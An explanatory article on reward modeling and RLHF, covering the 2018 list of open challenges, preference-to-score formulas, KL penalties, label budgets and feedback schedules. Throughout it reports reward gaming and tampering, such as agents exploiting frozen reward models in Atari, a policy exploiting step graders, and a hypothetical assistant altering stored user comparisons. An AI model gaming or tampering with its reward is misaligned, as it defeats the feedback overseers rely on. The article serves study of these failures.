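# The reward–result gap and the other open challenges of reward modeling

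## Reward modeling and the five challenges named in 2018

Reward modeling is a way of training an AI system for a task whose goal nobody can write down as a formula. It builds on reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts toward actions that bring more of it. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Answering email has no score, but the inbox's owner can usually tell a good reply from a bad one. In reward modeling, people judge examples of the system's behavior, a neural network learns to predict their judgments, and its predictions serve as the reward.

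In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues built a research program around this method at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They asked how to create agents that behave as their users intend, and proposed that a reward model learn what to achieve while a policy learns how to achieve it. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses its actions. They also named five challenges that could each stop the method from scaling to harder tasks, and ten possible remedies.

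The method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has since become an ordinary part of building language models. Lambert (2025) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages of training. Developers also train models to imitate good answers, and they use reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. Human preferences still matter most for qualities that no program can check, like tone, tact and helpfulness, which come up often in email.

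### How the loop works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran the loop on Atari games and simulated robots, as three processes going on at once:

1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the reward model currently predicts.
2. Software picks pairs of clips from the policy's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person marks one clip as better, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared, in which case the pair goes unused.
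3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

Using a reward model saves human time. A policy may need thousands of hours of experience, which is more than people can judge. In these experiments, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions, at three to five seconds per comparison, and the reward model scored the rest. Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human work. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which a reward would be hard to write by hand.

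With language models the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response, so the reward model gives one score per response. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four texts. They had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently and their scores drifted as the policy changed. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked in larger batches. They collected comparisons, fit the reward model and optimized the policy, and could then repeat these steps if needed. People preferred their policy's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned by imitation.

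### From comparisons to scores

A comparison records which of two things a person liked better, and says nothing about by how much. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns such records into scores. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give a pair of answers that shows how. A student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. Answer A suggests an apology, an explanation and a new date. Answer B suggests saying you were busy, and that professors have to deal with it. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

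P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%. Equal scores would give 50%. For a video clip, r is the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps in the clip. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

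Training adjusts the network to assign higher probability to the choices people made. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks A in the example, the loss is 0.20 and the scores barely move. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.70, and training pulls the two scores toward each other, or past each other if enough labels agree.

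The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 82%, so a single score means nothing until someone fixes a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point so that human-written summaries averaged zero. The formula also implies that people make almost no mistakes when the difference is large, but in practice they still do. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however far apart the scores are.

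### KL divergence and the penalty

The reward model has only seen certain kinds of behavior, and a policy under optimization can move away from them. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far it has moved. If π₀ is the starting policy, π the optimized one, and y runs over the possible responses, then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

If an assistant opens half its emails formally and half casually before training, and 90% formally afterward, the divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be zero if nothing had changed.

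Trainers commonly subtract a penalty based on this quantity from the reward. In the form that Ziegler and colleagues used, the policy receives

R(y) = r(y) − β · log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

for each response, and the penalty averages out to β times the KL divergence. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting policy to write a certain reply, the logarithm is 3.0, and a β of 0.1 takes 0.3 off the score. A larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. In some runs the team let β vary automatically to reach a chosen divergence, 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for cheerful text.

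The penalty keeps some variety in the outputs and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. When Ziegler and colleagues left it out and optimized for positive sentiment, the policy produced strings like "easily easily easily". A bug in the same project showed that the penalty can't correct a wrong reward. A coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language while optimizing for the opposite of what people had asked for. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and by morning the model was responding to every prompt, however innocent, with fluent, sexually explicit text.

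*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a more general reason for caution. It compares the reward model being optimized with a "gold" reward model that stands in for the true reward, meaning what the user actually wants. The KL penalty raised the optimized reward model's score at a given KL divergence, but brought no measurable gain in the gold score.

### Two assumptions and a disclaimer

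Leike and colleagues based their program on two assumptions. One is that a system can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. They reasoned that most humans can learn what others want, and that machine learning handles fuzzy concepts well, such as what makes a cat look different from a dog, when it has enough labeled examples.

The early language experiments give this mixed support. Ziegler and colleagues found that labelers preferred their model's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 96% of the time, but the model mostly copied whole sentences from the posts. The team had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check for accuracy. So the reward model had apparently learned what the labelers were checking, not quite what the researchers wanted. Stiennon and colleagues responded with detailed instructions and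 constant contact with their labelers, who then agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons. The researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Better labels clearly help, but even careful people differ about a quarter of the time on a task like this, and it is unclear what "accurately enough" could mean beyond that.

The other assumption is that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behavior. A backflip is easy to recognize, for example, but hardly anyone could steer a simulated robot through one joint by joint. If the assumption holds, people can train agents to do things they could not do themselves. Leike and colleagues conceded that judging a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard as working it out, although an explanation usually makes the answer easier to judge. They proposed recursive reward modeling for tasks that people can't evaluate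 alone. In this method, agents already trained with reward modeling help the user evaluate the next agent.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) proposes a research direction, a set of questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling scales. It states explicitly that success is not guaranteed and warns readers not to mistake the direction for a plan that will achieve alignment once carried out. It also sets aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow, and considers only one agent and one user.

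Their case for trying was partly that a suitable reward function must exist. If any behavior is acceptable at all, a function that gives reward only while the agent's history stays acceptable will do, since every policy that is optimal for it behaves acceptably. The argument is sound but of little practical help, because nobody knows how to write that function down. The challenges arise in getting a real reward model to represent the function, learn it from a feasible amount of data and extend it correctly to new cases, and then in getting the policy close to optimizing it.

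### The five challenges

A personal assistant might read its user's incoming email, draft replies and send them. It would learn from the user comparing pairs of drafts.

The first challenge is the amount of feedback. With unlimited comparisons of the right kind, a reward model could in principle look up every case. But a user might compare only a few hundred drafts before losing patience, and the reward model has to learn from those how to address a boss, a landlord and an old friend.

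Another challenge is the distribution of examples on which people give feedback. If the user has compared only routine work replies, the reward model's scores may be unreliable when the assistant has to reply to news of a death. This is distributional shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it now receives. It also matters during training, because the reward model has to score kinds of drafts the policy has never written in order to steer the policy toward good ones and away from bad ones.

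Reward hacking means getting more reward than the user intended through a loophole. One kind, reward gaming, exploits errors in the reward model. For example, if the drafts the user preferred happened to contain more thanks, the policy may learn to thank everyone four times per message. If an assistant instead got into the file of stored comparisons and changed the user's answers, that would be reward tampering. Both can be hard to distinguish from ingenuity, since a surprising email that gets results may be just what the user hoped for.

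Unacceptable outcomes are mistakes that the assistant must not make even once. Leike and colleagues remarked that there are emails a personal assistant should never write, and forwarding everyone's salary to the whole company would be one. The policy has to learn to avoid such an email without ever having sent it, so it can't use the usual method of trying something and receiving a low reward.

The last challenge is the reward–result gap, the difference between the reward model and the reward function that the trained policy appears to optimize. Suppose the reward model correctly scores a short, honest refusal above a vague promise, but the assistant keeps writing vague promises. Perhaps it almost never tried a refusal during training, or training stalled too early, or the incoming mail has changed since. Making the reward model more accurate would not by itself fix this, because it already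 scores the two replies correctly.

### The ten proposed remedies

Leike and colleagues matched each remedy to the challenges it was meant to address. They called the remedies directions to explore and did not claim to know that any would work. The middle column applies each remedy to the email assistant.

| Remedy | For the email assistant | Challenges it was meant to address |
|---|---|---|
| Online feedback | The user keeps comparing new drafts while the policy trains | Amount of feedback; feedback distribution; reward hacking |
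| Off-policy feedback | The user judges emails that the assistant has not written | Reward hacking; unacceptable outcomes |
| Leveraging existing data | The reward model also learns from text that people have already written | Amount of feedback |
| Hierarchical feedback | The user judges wording and overall strategy separately | Amount of feedback |
| Natural language | The user states wishes in words, such as "don't promise dates" | Amount of feedback; feedback distribution |
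| Model-based reinforcement learning | The assistant predicts what an email would lead to, and scores that before sending | Reward hacking; unacceptable outcomes |
| Side-constraints | A separate learned model blocks forbidden emails | Reward hacking; unacceptable outcomes |
| Adversarial training | A deliberate search for failures supplies new training examples | Reward hacking; unacceptable outcomes; reward–result gap |
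| Uncertainty estimates | The assistant asks the user when the reward model is unsure | Amount of feedback; feedback distribution; reward–result gap |
| Inductive bias | Designers choose a network that extends sensibly from few examples | Amount of feedback; feedback distribution; reward–result gap |

The list omits the KL penalty, which Lambert describes as the most common change that trainers now make to the objective. Some of the remedies also conflict with each other. Adversarial training finds failures that the user then has to review, and Leike and colleagues warned that it might fix one problem while raising the demand for feedback beyond what anyone can provide.

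Six of the ten remedies address the amount of feedback. Only three address the reward–result gap: adversarial training, uncertainty estimates and inductive bias. All three were also meant for other challenges, and they fit the gap less well than the table suggests. Adversarial training can prepare a policy for hostile inputs, and a policy that defers to the user when the reward model is unsure may do less harm in unfamiliar situations. Both relate to causes of the gap that Leike and colleagues named. But they discussed inductive bias almost entirely as a property of the reward model, which may be correct even when there is a gap. The three remedies offer no obvious help with the more ordinary causes they listed, such as rewards that come too rarely, badly chosen training settings and too little exploration.

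## Deciding how much human feedback to collect

A few hundred comparisons may be enough for the owner of the email assistant, depending on what the reward model can do before it trains on them. In 2017, a reward model started from random numbers, and the comparisons had to teach it both what a ball looks like on a screen and that missing the ball is bad. Today, a reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text. Developers still buy far more labels than they did in 2017 because they now train one assistant to handle almost any request, rather than one policy per game.

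### A few thousand labels per game

Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each of their simulated robot tasks, and came close to the scores that ordinary reinforcement learning reached with the true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, which a program generated from the true reward, the robots did slightly better than with ordinary reinforcement learning, possibly because the learned reward gave credit for movements that usually come just before success. Atari was harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. The method matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but on Q*bert the policy trained on human labels never cleared the first level.

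The team chose the clip length to get more out of each label. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. The team therefore looked for the shortest clip at which judging time began to grow in proportion to length, and settled on one to two seconds.

At four seconds each, 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for the same run cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that cutting the number of labels further would save little, which was true for a task that anyone can judge that quickly.

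Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, looked for a richer source of information than comparisons. They estimated that a person comparing clips supplies only a few hundred bits per hour. So they added demonstrations, recordings of an expert playing the game, and trained in this order:

1. The policy learns to imitate the expert's recordings, three to nine episodes per game.
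2. The policy plays, software draws pairs of clips at random, and an annotator compares the first 500 pairs.
3. The reward model trains on those comparisons, and the policy trains on the recordings again, now with rewards attached.
4. The usual loop of playing, comparing and retraining then runs for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each.

The full schedule used 6,800 labels, and the team also tested a half, a quarter and a sixth of that number (3,400, 1,700 and 1,133). At their rate of 750 labels an hour, these schedules amount to between an hour and a half and nine hours of work. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and in six of them the advantage held in every condition tested.

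Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Q*bert, the policy did better with demonstrations and the smallest label schedule than with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the recordings, usually a single episode, gave much of the benefit. In some runs, the software also used the demonstrations to create labels automatically. It paired each early clip with a clip of the expert and marked the expert's as better, which increased the total from 500 labels to 1,500. This helped in games where good moves are hard to find by chance, but it hurt in Breakout because the expert had not used the best strategy.

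Most of these labels came from a program that read the game score. Labels from human annotators worked about as well in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The annotators mislabeled 5 to 10% of pairs, but these errors did serious damage only in Montezuma's Revenge. The larger problem, which more labels from people who judged the game the same way would not have fixed, was that annotators favored hitting the ball over scoring in Pong and Breakout. As a result, the reward model sometimes made it worthwhile to miss the ball and collect an easy hit on the restart.

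### From 5,000 comparisons to 40 million

The amount of feedback needed has varied much more among language tasks. Ziegler and colleagues needed 5,000 four-way choices to change a language model's style. Labelers then preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. Training on 20,000 choices brought no improvement, as labelers split about evenly between the two models in direct comparisons, but training on fewer than 5,000 reduced quality.

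Summarization used many more labels and benefited less from them. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred the model trained on 60,000 labels to one trained on 15,000 in 79% of cases, but they preferred a model trained on 30,000 labels to the 60,000-label model in 60% of cases. Ziegler and colleagues attribute the second result to noise. The extra labels may instead have mostly reinforced the copying that labelers had been rewarding by accident.

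Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons more carefully, and the labeling took thousands of hours. Even at 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes. They found that each doubling of the data, from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. So eight times as many labels raised accuracy by roughly 3.3 points, about as much as a model three and a half times larger would have.

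Developers of general-purpose assistants collected even more feedback. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and asked labelers to rank between four and nine answers to each. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons from a single prompt. People preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. A year later, Meta collected over 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models and reported that reward-model accuracy was still improving with more data.

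The largest datasets since then consist mostly of preference pairs that people did not label directly. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues assembled 40 million preference pairs. People verified a much smaller portion, and language models used those judgments to guide their curation of the rest. Leading developers now rarely publish how many human labels they buy, and academic work in 2026 still relies on public datasets from 2022 and 2023. Published figures therefore support an estimate in the low millions of labels for a general assistant around 2023, but there is little evidence of how many a frontier developer buys today.

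### How pretraining changed the price

Leike and colleagues guessed in 2018 that alignment might get easier as agents became more capable. An agent that can do many real-world tasks may already have had to learn concepts such as fairness, cooperation and what other people are thinking. Explaining a goal using those concepts should then take much less feedback than teaching the concepts from scratch. But they also warned that a system that generalizes differently from people may solve a task in ways nobody wanted, however many labels it gets.

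Both points are about inductive bias, the built-in tendencies that determine how a learning system extends a few examples to new cases. In 2018, "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" expected better tendencies to come mainly from network design. It noted, for instance, that common networks extrapolate in straight lines, so an extreme input can receive an absurdly large reward. In practice, most of the improvement came from using existing data, another remedy the paper listed.

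They described two ways to do that. One was to pay people to annotate existing material. They estimated that annotating all 500,000 hours of feature-length film in the Internet Movie Database would cost about $50 million. The other was to train on the material without labels, which is what developers did. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection. Representing that an email is insulting helps the model predict the reply.

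A reward model then reuses that network. Ziegler and colleagues added a final layer to a pretrained GPT-2 model to turn its internal description of a text into a single score. That description has 1,280 numbers, so the new layer starts with roughly 1,280 random weights on top of 774 million trained ones. Because the pretrained model already captures English and what makes a sentence cheerful, the comparisons mainly have to establish that people want cheerful text here. That is probably why 5,000 labels were plenty for sentiment.

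The pretraining data has to fit the task, though. Ibarz and colleagues tried starting their Atari reward model from a network trained on small photographs, and it helped only slightly in a few games. Features learned from photographs of frogs and trucks are presumably of little use for judging whether a Pong paddle is in the right place. They also tried learning from unlabeled game frames, again without much benefit.

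### A test with 500 labels

If pretrained models already represent what people like, a few hundred labels should be enough to train a predictor of their preferences. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) tested almost exactly this in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*. They ran answers through a language model and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. From 500 labeled pairs, they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that weights those numbers to predict whether people would choose the answer. Training the probe took under a minute. They then used it to label 50,000 more pairs and trained the language model on those.

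They compared this with training directly on the human labels. The main test used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful answer. When both methods had 500 human labels, the probe produced the better model in four of five cases. For the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, the probe's version won 47% of head-to-head comparisons and lost 29%. With the probe kept at 500 labels, it still did better for four of the five models when DPO had 1,000, but worse for all five when DPO had 2,500.

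So the probe made 500 labels somewhere between two and five times as useful, which helps but is far from making human labels unnecessary. The paper also reports that the probe was competitive with 50,000 human labels in many settings, but the most striking of those results deserve some suspicion because they come from a different training method called IPO. On another dataset, the 14-billion-parameter model trained with IPO on the probe's labels won or tied only 15% of the time against one trained on *random* labels, so something other than label quality apparently determined those results. An AI judge also did nearly all of the scoring, although a small check with four human annotators and 250 pairs found results in the same direction.

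Training a model on mainstream preferences may weaken its pretrained knowledge of other people's preferences. Galatolo and Beloucif tested this with a dataset of preferences from people of many countries and backgrounds. In the pretrained model they examined, the activations for chosen and rejected answers were visibly separated. In the version its developer had trained on mainstream preferences, that separation had shrunk or disappeared, although the same kind of training increased the separation on the standard datasets. The evidence is a comparison of averages, so it doesn't prove that the information is gone. But it fits the idea that a finished assistant is a worse starting point than a raw model for learning the preferences of people its developer did not ask.

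So the 2018 guess holds up fairly well for preferences that are common in the training text and easy to state. It holds up less well when the intended goal differs subtly from something else the labelers like, as with the copied summaries, or when the people concerned differ from those who shaped the starting model.

### Putting preferences into words

The reward model learns from a comparison which email was better. The owner could usually also explain why, for example "the other one promises a date I can't keep." Leike and colleagues hoped to translate such remarks into training data, so that one sentence could replace many comparisons. Language models have made this practical in several ways.

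In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles and had a language model use them to pick the less harmful of two answers. These choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, while people still compared answers for helpfulness. Developers call this method AI feedback. It appeals to them because, once the principles are written, producing more labels takes little extra human effort.

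How good the labels are depends heavily on the judge and on the question. Galatolo and Beloucif asked instruction-trained models to label three datasets themselves:

| Model acting as judge | Choices made by people (HH-RLHF) | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 48.7% | 66.7% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 51.2% | 85.0% | 63.4% |
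| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 47.2% | 89.9% | 71.2% |

The larger judges score well on Nectar and UltraFeedback, but GPT-4 labeled both datasets, so a high score there means agreeing with another AI. On the dataset labeled by people, no judge beat the 50% that guessing would give. People agree with each other on only about 63% of those pairs, which leaves little room above chance, yet the probe reached 57 to 62%. The judges are small models by current standards, and stronger ones do better, but the comparison still suggests checking an AI judge against labels from the people it is supposed to stand in for.

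Reward models can also reason in words before they choose. *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) uses this to get more training data from a small set of human labels. For each labeled pair of answers, the model writes several arguments about which is better, without seeing the label. Training then favors each argument that ends at the answer people chose over each one that doesn't, so five arguments, two right and three wrong, yield six training pairs from one human label. Pairs count for more when the model was confident in both arguments.

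With 3,000 labels from a set of 80,000, the model picked the better answer 80.4% of the time on RewardBench, a common test of reward models. An ordinary reward model trained on the same 3,000 labels scored 61.2%. On medical questions, with another 3,000 labels, the scores were 83% and 68%. The method plausibly improves accuracy, but the size of the gain may be overstated. The ordinary reward model scored 47% and 44% on two other tests, worse than guessing, which suggests that it was a weak baseline. Removing either of the method's two main parts also lowered accuracy by 16 points or more, to slightly below the ordinary model's level. It would be surprising if the two parts produced such a large gain together when neither helps on its own.

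People can also write rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached, written for one prompt or one kind of prompt. For a reply about a late delivery, it might give three points for admitting the delay and two for naming a new date that is free in the calendar, and subtract four for blaming a colleague. An AI judge checks each criterion, and the total serves as the reward. A rubric can score every draft the policy writes for that prompt, whereas a comparison covers only two. For OpenAI's medical test *HealthBench* (2025), 262 physicians helped write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues found that training on such rubrics worked better for medical questions than training on a judge's single overall rating.

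Pretraining made it possible to use natural language to reduce the amount of feedback needed, and this has come closest of the proposed remedies to working as intended. But a written standard covers only what somebody thought to write down. For example, the written instructions that Ziegler and colleagues gave their labelers did not mention copying.

### Scoring single steps

Hierarchical feedback was meant to let users judge an agent's work at several levels. In the 2018 example, an agent writing a fantasy novel would get low-level feedback on spelling and tone and high-level feedback on plot and character. The part that became common is step-level scoring of reasoning, mostly in mathematics. If a ten-step solution ends in a wrong answer, labels on each step show where it went wrong, which a single label on the whole solution can't do.

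Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. When the resulting reward model chose among many attempts at each problem, it picked a correct solution for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for a model trained only on whether final answers were right. Labeling steps improved accuracy but took more human effort, since each solution needed about ten labels, while labeling final answers had required no people.

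Later work scored steps without human labelers. A program can take a half-finished solution, have the policy complete it many times, and score the latest step by how often the completions reach the right answer. But if a program can check the final answer, training can often use that check directly. DeepSeek-AI did this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and listed step-level reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, because steps were hard to define and grade reliably, and the policy learned to exploit the grader. Step scores also cover only the low level of the original proposal, so they don't help an owner judge how the assistant has handled a difficult client over a month.

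### What people still label

Automatic checks have replaced human feedback in mathematics and much of programming, and AI judges now make a large share of routine comparisons, such as which reply is more polite or follows its instructions better. People have fewer judgments left to make, but these are harder.

Some human feedback requires expertise, like writing medical criteria or deciding between two plausible treatment plans. Some concerns taste, or communities whose preferences a standard judge doesn't reflect. People also supply the reference labels used to check whether an AI judge can be trusted.

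Planners tend to forget that evaluation also requires human judgments. To compare two summarizers, Ziegler and colleagues asked three people about each of 1,024 articles, which makes 3,072 judgments for one line in a table of results. Two such evaluations use more judgments than the 5,000 that trained the style model. To measure agreement, they also collected five answers from different labelers for 5% of the training questions, which adds a fifth to the number of judgments needed for training.

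### Working out a budget

The cost of collecting feedback is roughly the number of comparisons times the minutes each one takes times the cost per minute. The table estimates this for four jobs. The Atari row uses the 2017 figures, and the summary row uses the actual number of comparisons with the low estimate of 2,000 hours. The pay rates of $20 and $150 an hour and the times for email and medical replies are illustrative assumptions.

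| Job | Comparisons | Time for each | Hours | Pay per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Atari game | 5,000 | 3.6 seconds | 5 | $7.25 | $36 |
| Tone of email replies | 5,000 | 2 minutes | 167 | $20 | $3,300 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 | 1.9 minutes | 2,000 | $20 | $40,000 |
| Medical replies, judged by physicians | 3,000 | 10 minutes | 500 | $150 | $75,000 |

An email comparison costs about 67 cents here, and a physician's comparison costs $25 because the physician is slower and better paid. The 3,000 medical labels cost as much as 112,500 email labels. At the physicians' rate, the summary project's 64,832 comparisons would cost $1.6 million. If the trend that Stiennon and colleagues measured also held for medical comparisons, doubling that set would cost the same amount again and raise accuracy by about one percentage point.

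The best plan therefore depends on the price of labels. For the email assistant, labels are so cheap that methods for saving them bring little benefit. The company can buy 5,000 comparisons, check whether the reward model is good enough, and buy more if it isn't. Physicians' labels are expensive enough that few-label methods start to matter. Five hundred labels for a probe would cost $12,500. Matching the probe's result by direct training would take between 1,000 and 2,500 labels, or $25,000 to $62,500, if the break-even point is the same for medicine as for general chat, which would need to be tested.

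Choosing which pairs to label can also reduce the number of labels needed. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, observe that once it is clear which answer in a pair is better, further labels on that pair are mostly wasted, even if the size of the difference is still uncertain. Their method keeps a confidence interval for the difference between the two answers' scores and requests a label for the pair whose interval is furthest from excluding zero. In an idealized case with 100 unrelated kinds of pair, one of them a near-tie with a difference of 0.1, a method that tries to measure every kind equally well needs on the order of 10,000 labels, while theirs needs about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

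Real savings will be smaller, because the proof assumes that people's choices follow the model's formula exactly. The method also aims to get every pair right, although near-ties may matter least to the email owner. In practice, collecting labels while the policy trains, on responses chosen for exploration, has saved more, about tenfold in one experiment.

Evaluation changes the medical budget most. At $25 a judgment, comparing two models once on the scale Ziegler and colleagues used would cost $76,800, slightly more than all the training labels. A developer would probably use an AI judge for everyday decisions and keep the physicians for checking that judge and the final test before release.

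## Choosing when to collect feedback: before training or throughout it

A comparison of two drafts helps most while the assistant still writes drafts like them, and training changes what it writes. The budgets above leave this out and count every comparison as equally useful.

Suppose the owner of the email assistant likes one apology in a reply about a late delivery but is irritated by each additional one. At first the assistant writes drafts with one apology or none, so the owner always prefers the draft with more. A reward model that learns "more apologies, higher score" gets every comparison right. The policy soon learns to write drafts with four apologies, which the reward model scores highest even though the owner likes them least and labeled every comparison correctly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real reward model that learned to give high scores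 to responses containing apologies.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this the reward-model generalization gap, meaning the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the kind of responses people labeled and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's responses. The gap matters because training moves the policy toward the unfamiliar responses that the reward model scores highly. Leike and colleagues considered distributional shift a worse problem for the reward model than for the policy. If the policy fails in new circumstances, further training against an intact reward model can sometimes repair it, but repairing the reward model generally takes new information about what people want.

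Collecting more comparisons of the starting policy's responses may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the usual procedure can end at the wrong policy even with unlimited comparisons of this kind. A reward model usually can't reproduce human judgment exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the responses in the data. Once the policy has changed, a different approximation would fit better, but more of the old data only gives a more precise estimate of the old one. For example, the straight line that best fits human judgment slopes upward for drafts with zero or one apology and downward for drafts with three to five.

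This argument would not apply to a reward model that was flexible enough to match the owner's taste exactly and had unlimited data. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so the data would eventually include drafts with four apologies, but no real dataset is that large.

### Freezing the reward model in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues tested what happens when the feedback stops. For each of their nine Atari games, they froze the reward model from the most successful run with 6,800 simulated labels and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps.

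The new agent did not do significantly better than the agents trained with online feedback in any game, even though its reward model was fully trained from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The agent had found behavior that the reward model overvalued, so the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed.

The frozen reward models had as many labels as the successful ones, so the amount of feedback can't explain the difference. More likely, the labels covered the route the first agent took through the game, and the second agent took a different one. With online feedback, annotators could mark a loophole as bad once the agent used it often enough for it to appear in the clips. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen.

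Christiano and colleagues had found a similar problem a year earlier. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, again with simulated labels, the resulting policies did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had apparently learned only part of the game from the early clips.

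Both results come from small networks that learned about each game almost from scratch. A pretrained language model starts out much better at judging unfamiliar inputs, so the collapse may be less severe there, but the drift still occurs. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained language models on four preference datasets and found that a frozen preference model, which plays the role of a reward model, became less accurate on the policy's newest responses as training went on.

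### Three ways to schedule the labels

A developer can collect comparisons in three ways:

1. **Once.** The starting policy writes pairs of responses and people compare them. The reward model trains on all the comparisons, and the policy then trains against the frozen reward model.
2. **In rounds.** The trained policy writes new pairs, people compare those too, and the reward model trains on the old and new comparisons together. The policy trains again, and the cycle repeats.
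3. **Continually.** The policy writes a small batch of pairs, people compare them right away, and both models take a small step before the next batch.

In the early Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected labels throughout training, at a rate that fell in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so each doubling of training time received roughly the same number of labels. This gave the reward model a good start and left some labels for situations the agent reached later. The schedule depended on contractors keeping pace, but they worked unevenly, which could concentrate the labels in a narrow part of a game. One simulated robot progressed irregularly because a contractor had departed from the usual schedule.

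Research papers also use "online" for a cheaper procedure that needs no new human feedback. The current policy generates responses, a frozen reward model or an AI judge scores them, and the policy is updated on the scored responses. Tang and colleagues studied this kind of online training, so their results don't measure the effect of collecting new human labels during training.

### Matching 200,000 labels with 20,000

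*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared all three schedules on a language model, plus a fourth procedure that also chooses which responses to compare. The Google DeepMind team started from a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma and used 200,000 varied training prompts, with one comparison for each. They used another 1,000 prompts for tuning and 1,000 more for the final evaluation.

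| Procedure | Who writes the compared responses | When the models update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | After all labels are in |
| Periodic | The policy from the previous round | Every 25,600 labels, retraining both models from their initial state |
| Online | The current policy | Every 64 labels, in small steps |
| Information-directed | The current policy, with the pair chosen for what its label could teach | Every 64 labels, in small steps |

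In the last procedure, the policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt. The software then picks the pair for which the predictions of a hundred small reward predictors differ most on which response the rater will prefer. For example, for a prompt about whether a remark was positive or negative, the policy wrote "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A rater's choice between those two would provide almost no information. The software instead selected a pair in which one answer was "positive" and the other "Neutral."

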